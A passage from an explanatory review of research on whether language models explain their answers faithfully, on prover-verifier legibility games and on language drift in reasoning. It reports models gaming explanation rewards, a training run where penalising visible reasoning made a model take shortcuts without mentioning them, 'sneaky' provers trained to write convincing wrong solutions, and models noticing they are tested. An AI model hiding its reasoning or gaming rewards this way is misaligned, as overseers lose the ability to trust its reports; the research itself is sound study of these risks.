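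The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because training the model in one style often made it worse at following the instructions for another. The untrained model produced 1,291 usable redactions of tweets and 2,743 of headlines, while the attribution-trained model produced 175 of tweets and 1 of headlines.

Transfer to other tasks was weaker and depended on the style of explanation. Attribution training on tweets raised the share of faithful attributions by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. Models trained on redactions or counterfactuals did poorly at explaining themselves faithfully on new tasks.

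Attribution training also improved faithfulness when the model could list any number of words. On tweets, the share of faithful explanations rose from 21.6 to 45.1 percent for the 7B model and from 23.4 to 43.5 percent for the 13B model. The 13B model listed words such as "hate" and "not" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Stocks" for headlines, so it had not just memorised a list of emotional words.

### What happened to accuracy

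Doi and colleagues measured accuracy before and after training and reported no significant drop. Their own figures show some large ones.

| Training | Tweets, 7B | Sentence pairs, 7B | Headlines, 7B | Tweets, 13B | Sentence pairs, 13B | Headlines, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Attribution | 80.4% | 68.5% | 53.2% | 78.8% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
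| Redaction | 78.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 80.7% |
| Counterfactual | 70.0% | 74.0% | 63.4% | 79.5% | 69.8% | 81.8% |

Accuracy fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Attribution training reduced both models' accuracy on headlines by about 22 points, and every style lowered accuracy on sentence pairs by 2 to 16 points. Accuracy on tweets rose in five of six cases.

These losses in accuracy may be avoidable. The loss function covered only the explanations, so training on the new examples did not directly reward correct labels. Training on correct labels alone raised accuracy to about 90 percent on all three tasks, but the researchers did not combine the two kinds of training.

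The losses in accuracy also make some of the gains in faithfulness harder to interpret. The test counts how often the model changes its answer when a word is hidden, and a model that has become less confident may change its answers more easily whichever word is hidden. On headlines, attribution training raised the 13B model's faithfulness score by almost 10 points while its accuracy fell by almost 22. Testing the trained model with random words hidden would show how much of the gain came from better explanations. On tweets, attribution training raised both accuracy and faithfulness, so lower confidence is a less likely cause of the gain there.

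### What untrained explanations already contain

Mayne and colleagues tested models as released, checking whether an explanation of one answer helped an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. The related questions came from real records, which avoids odd sentences with random words in them. Two features could differ at once, so the test can also show whether an explanation captures how features work together. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent. Mayne and colleagues argue from such results that explanations contain information about how models decide, especially since a model's own explanations helped slightly more than those from other models.

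Some of the improvement came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4 percent of the time without the explanation and 18.2 percent with it. Better observers gained less from the explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, which is 34 percent of the possible improvement, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, or 23 percent of the possible improvement.

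No explanation could have earned a perfect score, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would provide 77.8 percent of the possible improvement. The model's explanations provided 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

The positive result is also an average over several tasks. On moral dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made the observers' predictions worse, and one model scored −30.4 percent.

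The study did not train any models, so it has no before-and-after figures for task accuracy. It does include a small analysis of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The model's explanations seemed to become more faithful during post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score as a training incentive. This might create a new trade-off with accuracy, because a model could raise its score either by explaining its decisions better or by making decisions that are easier to explain, such as diagnosing heart disease from age alone.

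### Rewarding a model for disclosing what changed its answer

Doi and colleagues prepared their target explanations before training began. Cheah and colleagues explain why no such set can stay correct. The word "secretly" might change one model's answer but not another's, so an explanation that cites the word would be faithful only for the first model. A model's decisions also shift as its parameters change, so an explanation that was faithful at the start of training may not be at the end.

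Cheah and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, a rule scored them, and training made explanations that scored above the group's average more likely. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned inserted text that had changed the answer, or left out inserted text that had not changed it, and 0 otherwise.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, were trained on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and questions about social situations. Some models trained on prompts with a random word inserted, such as "smilingly". Others trained on prompts with someone's opinion added, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and the suggested answer was always wrong. In half of the examples the insertion had changed the model's answer, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning it.

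Before trying this, the researchers had used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between Qwen3's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words. But when asked to explain their answers, the trained models still struggled to mention the words they had correctly identified.

Reinforcement learning changed the explanations. The table gives the correlation between influence and mention, first on new examples from the training tasks and then on two datasets the models were not trained on.

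| Model and insertion | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

Models learned to disclose inserted opinions better than inserted random words, and what they learned about random words hardly transferred to new datasets. Learning to disclose one kind of insertion also transferred little to the other. Llama 3.1 reached 0.178 in one direction, but the paper's text and results table give different directions for this figure.

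Much of the success with opinions could come from a simple rule of mentioning the teacher whenever the model's answer matches the teacher's. Because the suggested answer was always wrong, a model that agreed with the teacher had probably changed its answer, so this rule would often produce accurate explanations. But an outsider who saw only the prompt and the answer could apply the same rule. Random words offer no such clue, which may be why they were harder. Swapping explanations between models, as Mayne and colleagues did, could help show whether the trained models had learned anything about themselves.

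The reward checks only whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a close variant. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one of the answer options made a model switch to a different option, in which Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained this choice by writing that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. The explanation earned full reward because it contained the word, even though it did not identify the word as the cause of the switch and contradicted the model's answer.

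Cheah and colleagues checked whether the trained models gamed the reward in two other ways, by copying more of the prompt into their explanations or by writing shorter ones. The models did not copy more of the prompt, but their explanations were shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant. The researchers warn that they may also leave out context people need to oversee the model, so more faithful explanations could be harder to interpret.

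They did not measure task accuracy before and after training. The reward applied only to the explanations, but the same network produces the answers, so training could have changed those too. They suggest adding a reward for task performance, but warn that this would put more optimization pressure on the answers and could make training unstable or encourage the model to game the reward.

Changes in the model's answers during training also affect the main result. The researchers labelled which insertions changed the answers only once, using the untrained model, although the argument against fixed explanations applies to these labels too. Some labels may have become wrong as training continued. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement may reflect answers that drifted towards the old labels.

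### Rewarding honesty and penalising admissions

A developer who sees a model describe a shortcut in its explanation might want to penalise that explanation. Comparing Cheah and colleagues' reward with a one-point penalty for any mention of the shortcut shows that penalising disclosure has a very different effect from rewarding it.

| What happened | Reward for accurate disclosure | Penalty for any mention |
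|---|---|---|
| The factor changed the answer and the explanation mentions it | 1 | −1 |
| The factor changed the answer and the explanation omits it | 0 | 0 |
| The factor made no difference and the explanation mentions it | 0 | −1 |
| The factor made no difference and the explanation omits it | 1 | 0 |

If training penalizes a model for explanations that reveal a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the explanation. Leaving it out earns more reward if the shortcut helps on the task. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4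 percent.

Penalties are appealing because they require only the text of the explanation. To reward accurate disclosure, developers must also know whether the factor changed the answer, which is why Cheah and colleagues inserted the factor themselves. Their reward also doesn't discourage the shortcut, because a model that follows the teacher's wrong answer and admits it scores as well as one that ignores the teacher's opinion and doesn't mention it.

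Rewards based on the quality of an explanation can also encourage omissions. Cheah and colleagues describe an earlier method, MARIO, that rewards a model when its explanation leads a separate judge to the correct answer. They argue that this favours persuasive explanations and may teach a model to leave its biases out of its explanations, since mentioning a bias rarely makes an answer more convincing.

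### What behaviour cannot reveal

All of these tests observe a model's inputs and outputs. Cheah and colleagues call the influence they measure a proxy for the model's internal computation. Their measurement shows that the word "secretly" changed the answer, but not how it did so or what else the model relied on in both versions of the question.

Suppose two models give the same answers and explanations for every possible question about heart disease. One estimates a patient's risk step by step, and the other compares the patient with cases it has memorised. They will score equally on every test in this section, even if their explanations describe a step-by-step estimate that only the first model makes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine or alter the models' computations.

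A yes-or-no measure of influence also misses factors that shift a model's confidence without changing its answer. If an inserted word lowers the probability of the answer "to be helpful" from 95 to 55 percent, the word counts as irrelevant under Cheah and colleagues' reward, and an explanation that leaves it out scores higher. Training on this reward could therefore teach a model to omit real but weaker influences.

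The tests also used settings where models had no clear incentive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model that explains diagnoses faithfully would still do so when it had such an incentive. They occasionally saw signs that a model had detected that it was being tested, and such a model might explain itself differently outside a test.

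## Does making reasoning easy to follow cost accuracy?

A faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't follow it. Readers can't check a model's solution to a mathematics problem, for example, unless they understand its steps. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot errors. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions less legible, and that training it to be legible as well made it less accurate.

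### A game between a prover and a verifier

Their method trains two language models against each other. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems. A much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a human checking the work of a more capable system.

Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
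2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning in two roles, which the prompt assigns. In the "helpful" role, the reward favours solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it favours solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The next verifier trains on the new sneaky solutions, so a trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next. In an early round, a sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade sales rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". By round 3, the errors were harder to see. One solution about the cost of paint divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it charged for four gallons instead of three.

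The ideal result is complete and sound. It is complete if the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts each of its solutions. It is sound if the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, provided the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks can only approximate this.

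The verifier also has to be the right size relative to the prover. The game worked well when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its reasoning was hard to follow.

### How well people could judge the solutions

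For comparison, the researchers trained a prover that was rewarded only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were mostly unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

Seventy-five paid raters then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model and made 15,983 judgements in all. They were slower on solutions from the prover trained for correctness alone, and OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

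Solutions from the game became easier to judge with each round. By the end, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover was also much more accurate than the starting model.

The time limit probably put longer solutions at a disadvantage, so some of the difference between the provers may come from length rather than clarity. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten raters, who judged the earlier rounds first and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

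### The legibility tax

The prover trained with the game solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. OpenAI says the game keeps half of the improvement from training only for correctness, which implies that the starting model solved about 40 percent.

The reward helps explain the loss. For each problem, the researchers subtract the average verifier score of a group of solutions from each solution's score. The helpful prover's reward then depends on the result:

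| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 |

A wrong but fairly convincing solution therefore gets a higher reward than a correct but unconvincing one. The researchers chose this reward because it trained better than one that always put correctness first. They suspect that under the alternative, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

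Some of the accuracy loss may come from the training game rather than from legibility. One network plays both the helpful prover and the sneaky one, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same parameters were also learning to write wrong solutions. The experiment covers only one set of fairly easy problems. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the loss, because their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text.

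### A solver and a translator

One proposal is to let a model reason without restrictions and train a second model to turn its working into a clear justification. This would also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning itself, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small open models. They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to get correct answers. They then froze it and trained a translator, built from the same model, to rewrite its solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The solver cannot adapt to the translator, just as REAL-X's predictor cannot adapt to the selector because it never trains on the selector's choices.

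The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
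| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8 percent of the time, so the system was almost as accurate as the solver alone. This is not very surprising, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator gave the 42 and the 126, left out the addition, and wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps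 but ended with 126. A reader can easily supply the missing addition here, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the one that needs checking.

The 22.3 percent for a single model is also a poor estimate of the legibility tax. That model had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also changed several parts of the original method, including the models, the training algorithm and the information available in the sneaky role. A fairer test would let the single model reason privately before writing a solution for the verifier.

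### When matching the answer is enough

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. This is a much weaker standard than the usual one. They prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. If the solver had reproduced the answer to the library problem from its training data, the translator could still write out a correct calculation, and the translation would count as faithful.

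An explanation only has to match the answer when the reader just needs to know whether the answer is right and can check the argument independently. A valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explainability, which means describing the model's reasoning, from legibility, which means that someone can verify the solution without knowing how the model reached it.

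The translator's justification is not enough when the reader needs to know why the solver gave its answer. Suppose the solver rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and the translator justifies the decision by citing the applicant's income. The decision might be defensible on that basis, but the text would hide possible discrimination. It would also mislead anyone trying to predict what the solver would decide about an applicant with the same income and a different postcode. Changing only the postcode could reveal its influence.

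Wrong answers are a problem even in mathematics, where the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the test problems. The translator had to keep those answers too, which meant writing an argument for a false conclusion. Readers are protected only if they or the verifier can find the flaw.

### Does training for correct answers make reasoning harder to read?

Many newer language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early case, R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards for correct answers and a simple output format. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

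*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation: training on human-written reasoning penalises a model for departing from ordinary language, but rewarding it for the final answer does not. The paper adds that leading models increasingly reason in non-standard language that is occasionally illegible.

Comparing models from different stages of training supports this explanation. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested two related models on Chinese mathematics problems. The first, trained on human examples and preferences, mixed languages in 8.8 percent of its answers. The second, trained with reinforcement learning for correct answers, did so in 77.4 percent. In a third model, mixing increased steadily during reinforcement learning. Mixed-language answers were also right more often than single-language answers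 to the same problems, so the reward reinforced the mixing. But the effect depends heavily on the prompt, and on English problems the second model mixed languages in only 0.6 percent of its answers.

Other evidence suggests that most reasoning remains readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate the reasoning of five models on hard problems they had solved correctly. Average scores ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent for whether a person could follow the reasoning, and from 95.3 to 99.4 percent for whether it included all the steps a reader would need. But the scale did not penalise long or meandering text, and a capable language model may be able to follow reasoning that a tired person could not.

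DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero, scored 99.2 percent on that scale, yet people found its reasoning harder to follow than summaries of it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning about short factual passages. Readers rated R1's own reasoning about 3.4 out of 5 for how easy it was to understand and follow, and summaries of it about 4.5. They also found the original reasoning far more mentally demanding.

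In the same study, Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of reasoning, and three of them answered most accurately after training on R1's original text. The researchers conclude that models should reason in whatever way works best and explain themselves to users separately. The experiment compared the texts as training material for other models. It did not test whether R1 itself would become less accurate if it reasoned more clearly. The high ratings for the summaries also don't show that they were faithful to R1's reasoning.

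Another way to measure legibility is to see whether reasoning helps a weaker model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models longer and longer openings of each piece and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39.

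That pattern has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked eleventh for helping weaker ones, but Kimi K2 ranked third for accuracy and first for helping weaker models. The correlation between the models' overall ranks on the two measures is only about −0.17. The models also differ in many ways besides how their developers trained them for correctness, and the study did not test human readers. Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is unavoidable or developers have just not trained for this kind of legibility. The second explanation is plausible, because developers use reward models to grade outputs during training, and the scores from three such models were almost unrelated to how much correct reasoning helped weaker models.

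### The cost of keeping reasoning in one language

Language is the easiest part of readability to control, so experiments on it give the clearest measurements of any loss in accuracy. Forcing a trained model to change how it uses language can make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues blocked a model from using English on Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on one mathematics test but improved on questions from China's college entrance examination.

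Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, started a model's reasoning with a sentence in the language the user had asked for. Across 11 languages, the share of reasoning in the requested language rose from 46 to 98 percent. Accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percent on competition mathematics but rose from 70.2 to 71.7 percent on easier school problems. Much of the loss on competition mathematics probably reflects how little practice the model had at reasoning in some of those languages.

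Rewarding readable language during training seems to reduce accuracy less. DeepSeek's researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, while accuracy stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. After researchers added a similar language reward, consistency recovered with no loss of accuracy. These rewards measure only which language the words belong to, so a model could earn the full reward with reasoning that nobody can follow.
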